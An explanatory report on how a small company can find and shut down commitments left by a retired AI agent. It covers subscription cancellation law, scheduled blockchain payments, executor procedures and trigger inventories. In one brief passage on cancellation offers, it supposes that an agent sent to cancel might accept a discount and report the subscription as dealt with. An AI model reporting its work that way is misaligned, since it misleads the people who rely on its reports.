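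The tea company's currency broker may not offer a timer, but the agent could have got much the same result with day orders. If it had placed a new order for the dollars each morning, the last one would have expired on the day the owner switched the server off. The company might have missed a good price on a morning when the agent started late, but that seems minor compared with an unexpected bill for £111,000.

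## Obstacles and law in cancelling paid subscriptions

The tea company's shipping trial renews automatically, so the plan continues and the seller takes payment unless the customer cancels. American regulators use the name "negative option" for any contract term that treats a customer's silence as consent.

The US Federal Trade Commission's request for public comment, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), describes four kinds of negative option plans. Under a prenotification plan, the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do. A continuity plan supplies goods or services until the customer cancels. An automatic renewal extends a fixed term when it expires. A trial conversion starts charging the customer when a free or cheap period ends.

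All four can be legal in the United States, and they are often convenient, since few businesses would want to reorder their phone service every month. Legal arguments are mostly about how clearly sellers must explain the terms and how hard they may make it to cancel.

### Common obstacles

Some sellers hide the cancellation controls or spread them over many pages. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) reports that the FTC's complaint against Genesis Tech, a network of apps, described a cancel button that leads nowhere. In 2025, the FTC alleged that cancelling Uber's membership scheme could take 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber replied that most people could cancel within 20 seconds.

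Other sellers accept sign-ups online but make customers phone to cancel. New York City's new rules list hanging up on these callers as an unreasonable barrier, according to Loeb & Loeb's *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (2026).

Many sellers respond to a cancellation request by offering a discount, which the trade calls a "save". A save can be a good deal for someone who wants a lower price, but an agent sent to cancel might accept it and report that it has dealt with the subscription. A company that uses an agent to cancel should therefore instruct it to decline every offer.

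Identity checks are the worst obstacle for a deployer that has lost its agent's password. In 2025, the FTC alleged that the gym chain LA Fitness made members sign in to a website to print a cancellation form, although many had joined in person and didn't know their login details.

### What inattention is worth to sellers

Many customers never reach these obstacles because they never try to cancel. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates how much sellers earn from people who keep paying for subscriptions they no longer value.

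Einav and colleagues used records from a large American card network for August 2017 to December 2021, covering ten services that included entertainment, security and newspapers. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber usually has to give the seller the new details, so a subscriber who does nothing loses the subscription instead of renewing it. They followed 635,021 subscriptions whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

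The services lost on average about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and fuel soon returned to its earlier level on the new cards, so the losses don't seem to come from people abandoning the card account.

One of their two models attributes the difference to inattention:

chance of cancelling in a month = λ × s

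Here, λ is the probability that a subscriber thinks about the subscription in a given month, and s is the share of remaining subscribers who no longer find it worth the price. The model sets λ to 1 just after a card replacement. In other months, λ averaged 0.18 across the services, and at that value a subscriber makes an active decision about once every five and a half months (1 ÷ 0.18).

Inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87% on average, compared with a simulation in which subscribers decided every month whether to keep paying. The increase ranged from 14% to 230% across services. At the service with the largest increase, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months instead of the simulated 3.9 months.

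The same data would also fit subscribers who pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance. A second model based on that assumption gave an average increase of 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but their data cannot separate the two explanations. Both models hold prices and the number of sign-ups fixed, although a change in the law might affect either.

The study excluded business payment cards, so its percentages may not apply to companies. However, a retired agent's subscription is an extreme case of inattention. Nobody at the tea company will consider cancelling the shipping account until somebody reads the card statement, and an easier cancellation page would help only after that.

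### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC has regulated negative options since 1973, but its original rule covers only prenotification plans for goods. In 2024, FTC staff estimated that 25 sellers were subject to the rule.

In October 2024, the FTC voted 3–2 to extend the rule to all four kinds of negative option, whether sold online, by phone or in person. The new text had four main requirements:

- Sellers could not misrepresent any important fact.
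- They had to disclose the main terms before taking billing details.
- They had to get the customer's express informed consent to the negative option before charging.
- They had to provide a way to cancel that was at least as easy as signing up.

The last requirement gave the rule its popular name, "click to cancel". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC Final Negative Option Rule*, sellers had to let people who signed up online cancel online, without requiring a conversation with a human or virtual representative.

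The FTC argued that existing law was piecemeal, with different rules for online and telephone sales, and that complaints kept rising. It received at least 33 complaints a day about negative options in late 2020 and more than 90 a day in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect the growing number of subscriptions.

Industry groups challenged the rule in court. Congress lets the FTC write such rules only if it defines the banned practices specifically and has reason to believe they are prevalent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Custom Communications Inc. v. FTC Eighth Circuit* argued that the FTC had done neither. It also argued that the rule overrode laws already governing subscriptions and that the FTC had skipped a required study of the rule's costs.

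The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case on the last argument alone. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of any rule change likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect, but in early 2024 one of its administrative law judges called its cost estimate "clearly unrealistically low", according to Manatt's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC's Recently Amended Negative Option Rule*. The FTC went ahead without the analysis, so the court struck down the whole rule on 8 July 2025, six days before sellers would have had to comply with the cancellation requirement.

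The decision restored the 1973 rule and left open whether the FTC could adopt a similar rule if it followed the correct procedure. Both Republican commissioners had voted against the 2024 rule, but the FTC defended it in court after Republicans took control, according to Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025).

In March 2026, the FTC restarted the rulemaking process by asking the public whether a new rule is needed. It also asked about the cost of compliance, which should help it avoid repeating the earlier mistake. Comments closed on 13 April, and the FTC can now propose a rule or take no further action, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). Loeb & Loeb reported in July that no federal click-to-cancel rule was in force.

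### The law that still applies

The FTC can still sue under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010. The act requires an online seller that uses a negative option to disclose all material terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. It doesn't define "simple", which was one reason the FTC wrote the more detailed rule.

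ROSCA can still be expensive for sellers. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made them go through four pages and six clicks to cancel, a process Amazon staff called "Iliad". On 17 September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had violated parts of ROSCA. Eight days later, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also requires Amazon to provide an easy way to cancel.

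More than half of US states now regulate subscriptions, according to *2026 Ad Law Summit Slides* (Patton, 2026). In California, which has one of the strictest laws, a seller may offer a discount to someone cancelling online only if it also shows a prominent button for completing the cancellation. In August 2025, two California counties announced a $7.5 million settlement with the meal-kit company HelloFresh, according to Mondaq's *Automatic Renewals and Risks*.

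New York City's rule took effect on 1 October 2026. A seller that breaks it must refund everything it charged after the customer's first attempt to cancel and pay a fine that starts at $525, according to Kelley Drye's *Summer 2026 Autorenewal Roundup* (2026). Customers should therefore keep a dated record of that attempt, even if it fails.

Visa requires merchants to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a trial, while Mastercard requires it three to seven days before, according to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026). For a 14-day trial on a Visa card, the merchant must send the link by day 7. The tea company's agent was still running then, so it could have received the message and let the trial continue. Visa also requires a label on the card statement showing that the charge follows a trial, which might help the owner work out what the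 payment is for.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for renewal reminders, a simple way to cancel, and a 14-day cooling-off period after some renewals and trials. The government planned to start these rules in spring 2026, then postponed them until at least autumn 2026, so they may not apply yet.

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required sellers to provide an online withdrawal function for contracts that consumers make online and have a right to withdraw from. That right usually lasts only 14 days, so the function wouldn't help with a subscription that someone discovers months later. Since 2022, Germany has also required a cancellation button for many continuing contracts made online. German courts have ruled against sellers that put the button behind a login, so a consumer can cancel without the account's password.

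### Whether a company can use these laws

Most of these laws would not help the tea company because they protect only consumers. California and New York State define a consumer as an individual buying for personal, family or household purposes, and UK and EU law also exclude ordinary business purchases. Someone whose personal agent signed up for a film service would have much more protection than a company whose agent signed up for shipping software.

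The 2024 federal rule would have covered sales to businesses, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Announces Final Click Cancel Rule*. Business customers therefore probably lost more from the court's decision than consumers, who can still use state laws. A future rule may be narrower, since the FTC has asked whether abuses are less common between "sophisticated business entities". That term hardly describes a twelve-person importer that didn't know it had a subscription.

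ROSCA is less clear because it refers to consumers without defining the term. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers under the broader law against unfair and deceptive practices. But only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce ROSCA, so the tea company could complain to them about the shipping seller but not sue under the act.

The company would have to rely mainly on its contract with the seller. If the contract requires 30 days' notice, the company may owe another month's fee even after asking the card issuer to block the charges.

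### Letting software cancel

A customer can generally authorise someone else to cancel a contract, and some companies offer this as a service. Rocket Money, for example, finds consumers' forgotten subscriptions and helps cancel them.

American law also gives some support to cancellation by software. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a record relating to a transaction cannot be denied legal effect solely because software created or delivered it, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the record. A cancellation notice would probably qualify. The seller could still question whether the customer had authorised the software, and the act does not require sellers to let automated visitors use their websites.

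A merchant can make automated cancellation difficult without refusing it outright, by sending a code to a phone, requiring a test meant to exclude bots, or banning automated access in its terms. The FTC has asked what part subscription managers and other third parties play in cancellations, but current federal law gives them no specific right to use a merchant's cancellation page.

A merchant could argue that an agent needs the merchant's permission, as well as the customer's, to sign in and cancel a subscription. Amazon made the same argument about purchases in November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity to stop the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from shopping through customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon also alleged that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser.

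New York City's rule may help consumers cancel through their agents, because it requires sellers to accept cancellation through every medium in which they accept consent. If a seller let a consumer's agent sign up through an API, a court might decide that the seller must accept cancellation through the API too. A seller that accepts sign-ups only through web pages would not have to accept cancellation through an API.

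### Proving authority over an agent's account

A seller has good reason to ask for some proof that a cancellation request is genuine, since otherwise a competitor could cancel the tea company's shipping software during its busiest week. The 2024 rule would have made it harder to justify excessive demands, such as requiring a passport to cancel when the seller had accepted an email address and a card number at sign-up.

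California's privacy regulations do not govern subscriptions, but they suggest a reasonable standard for checking an agent's authority to cancel one. When someone asks a company to delete personal data on a consumer's behalf, the company may ask for the consumer's signed permission. It may also ask the consumer to verify their identity or confirm the permission directly.

For the shipping account, the equivalent would be a signed letter from the tea company's owner giving the account's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the date and amount of the charge. A reply from an address on the company's own domain would add some assurance, and the owner could provide both without the agent's lost password.

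The seller might object that the account is in a different name, particularly if the agent invented one. But if it won't treat the tea company as its customer, it will struggle to justify charging the company's card. The owner can ask the seller either to cancel the account or to explain who authorised the payments.

An agent can avoid most of this by turning off renewal as soon as it opens a trial, while it still has the password. Many sellers let a cancelled trial run to its end, but others close the account at once, in which case the tea company would lose two free weeks of the shipping software.

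## Scheduled transactions on blockchains

The tea company can write to the shipping software seller and argue about who owns the account, but it may have nobody to contact about the blockchain job, which pays an overseas grower in digital currency every Monday. Only someone with the right cryptographic key can cancel that job, and the agent may have had the only copy of the key.

A blockchain is a record of accounts and payments, with identical copies stored on many independent computers. A smart contract is a program at an address on a blockchain. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, on the website of the Ethereum blockchain, a contract can have its own balance, runs as programmed, and by default stays on the blockchain permanently.

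### Why a contract cannot start itself

A smart contract does nothing until an account or another contract sends it a transaction, which is why Chainlink's *What Is Scheduled Smart Contract Execution?* warns that the term "self-executing", often used for these contracts, can mislead. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* adds that an account has to sign every transaction with a private key, which works like a password.

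Ethereum executes a transaction as soon as it is added to the blockchain and has no built-in way to schedule one for later. If contracts ran on their own timers, the computers that store the blockchain might get different results and no longer agree on its contents.

A contract that pays a grower every Monday needs a new transaction every Monday. If the agent sent these from its own server, the payments would stop if the server did. A keeper network hosts the trigger instead, by paying outside operators, called keepers, to watch for a condition and send the transaction when it is met.

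### One job on Chainlink Automation

Chainlink, which provides services for blockchains, ran a keeper network called Chainlink Automation until 31 July 2026. Its documentation describes every stage of a job:

1. The agent connects a wallet, which is software that holds a private key. It enters the contract's address, a limit on the computing work for each run, and a starting balance. Chainlink's *Register a Custom Logic Upkeep* also has an optional field for an email address, which receives a warning when the balance is low.
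2. The balance, in a digital currency called LINK, goes to a registry contract that keeps track of all the jobs.
3. The operators repeatedly run the job's condition check on their own computers, at no charge.
4. When the condition is met, the operators agree that the job is due and sign a report. The registry verifies the report, and the payment goes ahead. Chainlink's *Automation Architecture* says this works even if some operators' computers are down.
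5. The registry deducts a fee from the balance.
6. To end the job, its administrator sends the registry a cancellation. Chainlink's *Cancel an Upkeep and Withdraw Funds* specifies that only the administrator's key can do this.
7. After a delay that varies by blockchain, the administrator can withdraw the remaining LINK.

A badly written job can repeat itself. Chainlink's *Automation Interfaces* tells developers to make the action idempotent, so that the condition is no longer met once the work is done. If the tea company's contract checked whether it was Monday but not whether it had already paid that week, the operators could pay the grower repeatedly until Tuesday.

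### How many payments are left

Suppose the company's job runs on a network with the same rules as Chainlink Automation. It has a balance B of 10 LINK, and each run costs c = 0.5 LINK. The operators run a job only while its balance is above a minimum, M, which here is 2 LINK. The number of runs left is:

(B − M) ÷ c = (10 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 16

The job can therefore run for almost four more months. These numbers are reasonable for a careful agent, since Chainlink's *Managing Upkeeps* advises keeping three to five times the minimum balance.

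The fee balance is separate from the money for the grower. Suppose the contract takes $400 in digital dollars from the company's wallet each week under an allowance, which permits it to move up to a set amount. If $10,000 of the allowance remains but the wallet contains only $4,800, the grower receives 12 payments and the thirteenth fails, even though the allowance would cover 25. If an employee then adds money to the wallet for another purpose, the payments can start again.

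The cost per run is hard to predict because Chainlink's *Automation Billing and Costs* calculates it in two different ways. Its formula applies the operators' percentage only to the cost of the job's own computing work, while its worked example also applies it to a fixed overhead. For the same run, the formula gives about 0.0067 LINK and the example about 0.0081. The fees for earlier runs, which are recorded on the blockchain, are a better guide.

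The minimum balance also changes with current transaction fees, so a job may stop when fees jump and resume when they fall, without anyone adding money. Anyone can top up a job's balance, and the grower would have good reason to.

### What ends a job

| How to stop the payments | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the job at the keeper network | Whoever has the administrator's key | The contract, which others may still be able to call |
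| Let the fee balance run out | Nobody has to act | The job, which anyone can fund again |
| Use a pause function in the contract | Whoever the contract's code allows, if its developer included the function | The job, and any money in the contract |
| Withdraw the allowance | Whoever has the key to the wallet that pays | The job and the contract, whose payments now fail |

For the tea company, withdrawing the allowance is the best first step. It doesn't require the agent's key, it takes one transaction, and it blocks the payment no matter who calls the contract.

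Cancelling the job may not prevent its action from being run, because a contract's functions may be open to everyone. Chainlink told developers that anyone could call a job's action unless they restricted it to an address reserved for that job. Chainlink's own contract for time-based jobs lacked this restriction until 11 December 2025, and the company recommended that customers replace older versions so that third parties could not trigger them.

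Some projects deliberately use several keeper networks. Blockworks' *MakerDAO Onboarded Another Protocol to Its Keeper Network* describes how MakerDAO, which issues the digital dollar DAI, added Chainlink to a group that already included Gelato and Keep3r. Cancelling a job at one of these networks would not stop the others from doing the same work.

### If only the agent had the key

Suppose the agent created the job's wallet on the rented server, and the owner then wiped the server. That would delete the server's copy of the wallet's private key, which can't be reset like a password. Chainlink's lookup tool finds jobs by the administrator's address, so on a similar network the owner could find the job and see its payments to the grower every Monday, but could not cancel it without the key. A backup of the server might contain the key, so the owner should look for one.

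The company that runs the network may be able to help by pausing the registry that holds the job. Chainlink paused some of its older registries, and according to Chainlink's *Migrate to v2.1*, customers could then only move their jobs to a newer registry or cancel them. But pausing a registry affects every customer on it, so an operator is unlikely to do it for one customer.

The worst case is a contract that holds the money itself and pays a reward to whoever calls it. Suppose the agent put the $4,800 into the contract and, to make the payments more reliable, offered $2 to anyone who triggers the weekly transfer. People run programs that search blockchains for rewards like this. The owner can't revoke an allowance because there isn't one, and can't use a pause function without the key. Even if every keeper network dropped the job, a stranger could trigger the transfer each Monday to collect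 the $2.

Each week would then cost $402, so the contract would make 11 payments and have $378 left. Nobody could withdraw that remainder unless the code provided another way. The owner's best option would be to ask the grower to send the money back.

### Services that have closed

Several keeper services have shut down since 2024, which may have ended some forgotten jobs that nobody could cancel.

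| Service | Closing date |
|---|---|
| Gelato Automate | 30 June 2024 |
| Gelato Functions, its replacement | 31 March 2026 |
| Chainlink Automation, version 1 | 30 June 2026 |
| OpenZeppelin Defender | 1 July 2026 |
| Chainlink Automation, version 2.1 | 31 July 2026 |

The date for Gelato Functions comes from KeeperHub's *Migrate from Gelato Functions*. KeeperHub sells a competing service and gains if Gelato's customers switch, though Gelato's *Guides* confirms the earlier closure. OpenZeppelin (2025) announced Defender's closing date a year in advance.

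Chainlink scheduled interruptions of 4, 8 and 24 hours in July before closing its network. Customers who had missed the announcement might have noticed the interruptions, but a job managed only by a retired agent would probably have stopped without anyone knowing.

KeeperHub still operates, and its workflows can start at a set time or in response to a blockchain event. They send transactions from a wallet the customer controls, whereas Gelato used its own dedicated addresses. KeeperHub also lets AI agents create, change and delete workflows through the Model Context Protocol. If the tea company's agent had used KeeperHub, the owner would need access to both the KeeperHub account and the wallet.

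Chainlink's replacement is the Chainlink Runtime Environment, which can run a job as often as every 30 seconds. It was still gaining features in October 2026, according to the company's *Changelog*.

The contracts that the jobs used to call remain after a closure, and a migration can bring an old job back. Chainlink suggests that customers add a contract that passes calls from the new network to the old contract. If a contractor moved all of the tea company's old jobs this way, the payments to the grower could start again. The added contract's owner could also stop them there, by withdrawing permission for the individual functions it calls.

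Closures can also make contracts harder to control. KeeperHub's *Migrate from OpenZeppelin Defender* warns that customers could not export their private keys from Defender. If only a key stored in Defender could pause a contract, the contract's owner had to authorise a new key before 1 July 2026 or risk permanently losing the ability to pause it.

### The Ethereum Alarm Clock exploit

Ethereum Alarm Clock, a scheduling project that dates from about 2015, has no operator who could shut it down. According to its documentation, nobody, including the developers, has privileged access.

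A user schedules a transaction by creating a contract that contains the instructions and enough money to pay for carrying them out. Anyone can carry out the transaction when it is due and collect a payment. Ethereum Alarm Clock's *Transaction Request* lets the owner cancel the transaction beforehand, but only until a short freeze period begins or somebody claims the right to carry it out.

In the documentation's example, the transaction is due at block 500 (a block is a batch of transactions), the freeze lasts 10 blocks, and claims open 100 blocks before the freeze. The owner can be sure of cancelling only before block 390, which is about 22 minutes before the transaction is due, since Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. Ethereum Alarm Clock's *Execution* explains that the freeze protects whoever carries out the transaction from paying to send it and then finding that the owner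 has cancelled.

If nobody carries out the transaction in time, anyone can cancel it and receive a small reward. The developers added the reward so that money would not stay in expired contracts forever.

In October 2022, attackers exploited a flaw in the cancel function of Ethereum Alarm Clock's smart contract. According to The Block's *Ethereum Alarm Clock's smart contract is being targeted by exploiters*, the function refunds the caller's transaction fee. Attackers set very high fees, and the function miscalculated the refund and paid back more than they had spent. While the attack was still going on, Thomas (2022), in *Alarm Clock Smart Contract Exploited on Ethereum*, put the losses at 204 ether, or about $266,000 at the article's exchange rate.

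The faulty Ethereum Alarm Clock contract was four years old, and at least 24 addresses had tried to exploit it, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ongoing Attack on ETH's Alarm Clock Identified, At Least 200 ETH Stolen* (2022). Some users had probably forgotten the money they left in it. If the documentation was still accurate, nobody could have paused the contract during the attack, so users could only try to withdraw their money before the attackers took it.

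### Reliable payments that someone can still stop

Many users want transactions that nobody can stop. MakerDAO warned that a failure in one of its automated systems could destroy DAI. People who lend or borrow through such a system may not want anyone to hold a key that can halt it, because a thief could steal the key or its owner could abuse it. The tea grower might also prefer a payment that the buyer cannot cancel after the tea has shipped.

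The tea company has much less need for this. If a payment fails, the grower will send an email and somebody can pay by hand. The company would be better off with a slightly less reliable contract that its owner can stop.

One compromise is a contract that several people control. It requires signatures from N of M keys before it acts, so it still works if the owners lose up to M − N keys. A common choice is four of seven, which lets them lose three. The tea company could make a two-of-three contract the job's administrator and give one key each to the owner, the office manager and the bookkeeper. The agent wouldn't need a key to keep the job funded, since anyone can add to the balance.

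Collecting several signatures can be slow in an emergency. A developer can reduce the delay by letting any one key pause the payments and requiring two to restart them. A thief with one key could then interrupt the payments but not redirect them.

Another compromise is a time limit. Ethereum Alarm Clock lets a scheduled transaction run only within a set window, and a contract for repeated payments can have an end date. If the tea company's contract allowed payments for 13 weeks, it could send the grower at most $5,200, however much money was in the wallet.

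The agent could have a key that can only extend the end date. Like the countdown timers at some exchanges, this would keep the payments going while the agent worked and let them lapse after it stopped. If the contract holds the money, it also needs a rule that returns any remaining funds to the company after the end date.

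## How executors find and close a dead person's commitments

If the tea company's owner died, somebody would have to find the owner's personal accounts, subscriptions and debts without being able to ask the owner about them. A will usually names an executor to do this. If there is no will, a court appoints an administrator, often a close relative, to do much the same. Executors have been settling estates for centuries, so the law has had time to deal with unknown accounts, false requests and late claims. A company that has switched off an agent also faces these problems.

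### The procedure in England and Wales

1. A relative registers the death, normally within five days, and receives a death certificate.
2. The executor looks for assets and debts in the dead person's papers, post and bank statements. A full year of statements should include payments that fall due only once a year.
3. The executor notifies each institution, which will generally ask for the death certificate and proof of who is responsible for the estate.
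4. After valuing the estate, the executor applies for a grant of probate, a court document that confirms the executor's authority. An administrator gets a similar document.
5. The executor can publish a notice that sets a deadline for unknown creditors.
6. After paying the debts and taxes, the executor distributes what is left and gives the beneficiaries a set of accounts.

English courts do not routinely discharge the executor at the end, though courts in many US states can. An English executor relies mainly on the public notice for protection against later claims.

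### A deadline for unknown creditors

An executor who distributes the whole estate can be personally liable if a creditor later makes a claim. Section 27 of the Trustee Act 1925, *Protection by means of advertisements*, reduces this risk. The executor announces the planned distribution in The Gazette, the official public record, and in a local newspaper, and gives anyone with a claim at least two months to send details. After that, the executor can distribute the estate based on the claims known by then. The Gazette's *Place a deceased estates notice* recommends publishing after probate is granted, so the two months start only then.

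The procedure has changed little in a century. Robert Fawcett Chambers of Keswick died on 1 July 1928. His executors' solicitors published a two-month notice in The London Gazette (1928) on 19 October, so the deadline fell 171 days after his death.

The deadline protects the executor but does not cancel the debt. A late creditor can still claim the property from whoever inherited it, but not from someone who has since bought it. The executor remains responsible for any claim they knew about, even an informal one.

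In Scotland, executors rarely publish such notices because creditors have six months from the death to make a claim, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *Streamlining Section 27 Notices*. The article suggests this may change because online shopping, banking and gambling make families less likely to know about a debt.

### What stops at death

Most automatic payments continue until a bank or merchant hears about the death, and a notice in The Gazette has no effect on a standing order.

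| Commitment | At the moment of death | Once the institution knows |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order | The bank keeps paying | The bank stops paying when it freezes the account |
| Direct debit | The merchant keeps collecting | The bank stops the payments, but the merchant may claim a debt from the estate |
| Subscription on a card | The merchant keeps charging | The card issuer closes the card, but the merchant may still bill the estate |
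| Power of attorney, which lets one person act for another | The authority ends | The bank refuses the attorney's instructions |

Someone acting under a power of attorney can lose that authority before learning that the person they represent has died. Many US states therefore protect people who act in good faith without knowing of the death. Under British law on cheques, by contrast, a bank's authority to pay a customer's cheque ends when the bank has notice of the customer's death.

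Lanyon's *Why aren't more firms signed up to the Death Notification Service?* reports that most banks freeze a dead customer's accounts until the executor has probate, though some release money for the funeral. A freeze stops payments the executor has not yet found. It can also stop payments the estate needs, such as the insurance on an empty house, so the executor should contact the insurer early.

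Some firms keep charging after they learn of a death. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, reviewed how investment firms treat bereaved customers and found delays and confusing communications, as it announced in *Bereaved families need support, not a battle with paperwork* (2026). Business Quarter's *FCA identifies failings in bereavement services* (2026) reports that some firms kept collecting advice fees after customers had died, sometimes until they received an original death certificate.

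### One notice to many institutions

British families once had to contact central and local government seven times on average to report the same death, according to Civil Service Local's *A Spotlight on Tell Us Once* (2018). With the government's Tell Us Once service, they fill in one form, and the service notifies bodies such as the tax office, the passport office and the local council. In the year to spring 2018, 399,000 people used the service and it sent 2.4 million notifications, about six per user.

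Tell Us Once can notify up to 30 services of a death and has covered all of England, Scotland and Wales since March 2020, according to DWP Digital's *100% coverage, an increase in online users and award nominations* (2020). The government estimated that the service saved more than £20 million a year, partly by ending benefit payments sooner.

The Tell Us Once service does not notify banks, energy companies, insurers or private pension providers, according to the London council RBKC's *Tell us once*. In November 2026, a minister said officials were still studying whether they could widen it, according to UK Parliament's *Tell Us Once Programme* (2026).

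The Death Notification Service, which Equiniti launched in 2018, covers part of the private sector. Lanyon, writing for the consumer organisation Which?, found that it reached 43 banks, building societies and insurers, but only 12 of 34 current account providers. Those 12 probably hold much more than a third of all accounts, because they include Barclays, Lloyds and Santander. In a Which? survey, only a third of people who had settled someone's affairs in the previous two years had used the service. Ten of its 43 members did not mention it on their websites.

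Equiniti checks the sender's identity and compares the death with official records before it passes on a notice. According to a leaflet from the Death Notification Service, the sender chooses which members to notify, and a member that finds a live account replies within ten working days. An executor can therefore notify a bank without knowing whether the dead person was a customer, and may discover an account that the person's papers did not mention.

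### Access to online accounts

An executor can open a dead person's letters but may not be allowed to read their email. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, proposed in 2014 to treat the two alike. Technology companies and privacy advocates objected, so the commission wrote the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (2015), as it recounts in *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA*. Most states have adopted the revised version, according to Nolo's *The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA)*.

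The act ranks a user's possible instructions. A choice made in the online company's own tool comes first, if the user could change it at any time. A will or similar document comes next, and then the company's terms of service.

If none of these settles the matter, the executor can obtain a catalogue of the dead person's messages, which gives the date, time and other party for each one but not its contents. This can still help the executor find commitments. If a film service sent a message on the third of every month, the dead person probably had a subscription.

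The executor can also ask the company to close the account. The request must include the death certificate and proof of the executor's appointment, and the company may ask for evidence that the account belonged to the dead person. The model text gives the company 60 days to comply, after which the executor can go to court.

The company can choose to provide a copy of the data instead of access to the account. An executor who receives only a copy might not be able to see which forwarding rules or scheduled tasks are still active. The act also forbids impersonating the user, so the executor cannot instead sign in and send messages as the dead person.

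Google and Apple let users plan for what happens to their accounts after they die. With Google's Inactive Account Manager, a user chooses how many months the account must be inactive before Google notifies selected people and shares chosen data with them. The user can also have Google delete the account. Google warns the user first, since a long illness could look the same as a death.

To use Apple's Legacy Contact, the person the user has named needs a death certificate and an access key that the user created beforehand. They can then retrieve data such as photos and messages, but not saved passwords or payment details. Neither tool cancels subscriptions with other companies, so the executor still has to find those.

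### How long it takes, and what executors miss

English law does not oblige an executor to distribute an estate within a year of the death, and complicated estates can take longer. A single institution can take up months of that time. Roberts reports in *FCA: Most firms unable to meet bereavement claims performance levels* that an FCA review of 15 life insurers found they took between 53 and 122 days to process a term insurance claim.

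In a trade body's survey of 25 investment and advice firms, respondents named probate and the legal stage as the main source of delay, according to Professional Adviser's *Probate and legal stage revealed as main source of delay* (2026). The firms had some incentive to blame this stage because it is largely outside their control.

Investment accounts are easy to overlook. *When culture, not compliance, shapes bereavement support*, an opinion article in Financial Reporter from the bereavement services firm Everest, says that weeks or months can pass before a wealth manager learns of a client's death. It attributes the delay to families, who tend to deal with the funeral, the bank and the life insurance first. That explanation is plausible, although Everest earns money by helping families with this work.

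Estimates of how many organisations an executor has to contact vary widely. Lanyon cites research for the charity Marie Curie that gives an average of 6.4, while Equiniti, which wants more companies to join its service, puts the figure at 21. Counts of contacts also leave out accounts that nobody found, so they cannot show how complete the searches were.

### What a company could copy

The person who made an estate's commitments has died, whereas the tea company is still in business and only its agent has stopped. The owner can therefore cancel the company's standing order without a court's permission. But the company remains liable for its debts, and retiring an agent doesn't entitle it to set a two-month deadline for suppliers' claims.

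The company should still notify its suppliers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that withdrawing an agent's authority does not by itself affect an outsider who has reason to believe the agent still has it. It cites *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case in which a man had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. His insanity ended her authority, but the trader did not know about it, and the man had to pay for what she bought.

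The packaging supplier is in a similar position if Monday's reorder still arrives from the company's mailbox. Telling the supplier by email that the company will no longer accept responsibility for automatic orders would not stop the workflow, but it would give the company a much better argument against paying for the next delivery of boxes.

A service like the Death Notification Service could also work for agents. A deployer would report once that an agent had stopped, and each participating company would search its records and reply if it found anything. The companies would need a reliable way to recognise the agent. Banks can match a dead customer's name, date of birth and address, but the tea company's agent may have used an invented name at one service and the office manager's account at another.

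Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that links each AI agent to a responsible person. When that person withdrew the agent's authority, the system would notify participating companies. A company that missed the notice would still stop accepting the agent's credential when it expired. Legislation would determine whether a registry entry counted as notice to everyone else. Companies could also be slow to join, since most current-account providers had still not joined the voluntary Death Notification Service several years after its launch.

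The executor's paperwork is easier to imitate. Online services could accept a signed statement from a company's director in place of the grant of probate, together with evidence linking the agent's account to the company. They could also commit to a deadline for replying, like the 60 days in the American act, and confirm in writing when they have closed the account. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already sends a similar letter to the person handling an estate after closing a State Pension record, provided it owes no arrears and no more than eight weeks have passed since the death, according to Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Estates* (2026).

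Like an executor, a company can also keep the agent's mailbox open and check its own bank statements for a year. This should reveal most services that send bills, but not the sales-reporting app, which neither charges the company nor emails the agent.

Other parts of the procedure depend on death being final. A dead person makes no new commitments, so an executor's list can only get shorter once the search is complete, whereas an agent restarted from a backup can add to the list. A bank can also check a death against a public register and freeze the accounts, knowing that the customer will not need them again. A service told that an agent has stopped cannot assume this, because the agent might be working again the following week and the company might want its workflows back.

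The tea company could not freeze its main bank account without also stopping wages. If it had given the agent a separate account with its own card, the owner could have frozen that account on the day of the shutdown. This would have stopped the warehouse rent payments too, but it would also have blocked the shipping trial's charge on day 14, even if the owner didn't know about the trial.

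## Building an inventory of triggers held by others

Executors of estates have to search for a dead person's commitments because few people leave a complete list. An agent's deployer can start an inventory of the agent's triggers on its first day. Each entry should state what the trigger does and how to end it, clearly enough for someone who has never seen it.

### What to record

A trigger's condition, holder, owner account, permission, action and expiry explain how it works. To decide what to do about it, the deployer also needs its identifier at the holder, the task that led the agent to create it, the method of cancellation, and whether it should survive a stop. The entry for the tea company's packaging reorder might look like this:

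| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | The automation service |
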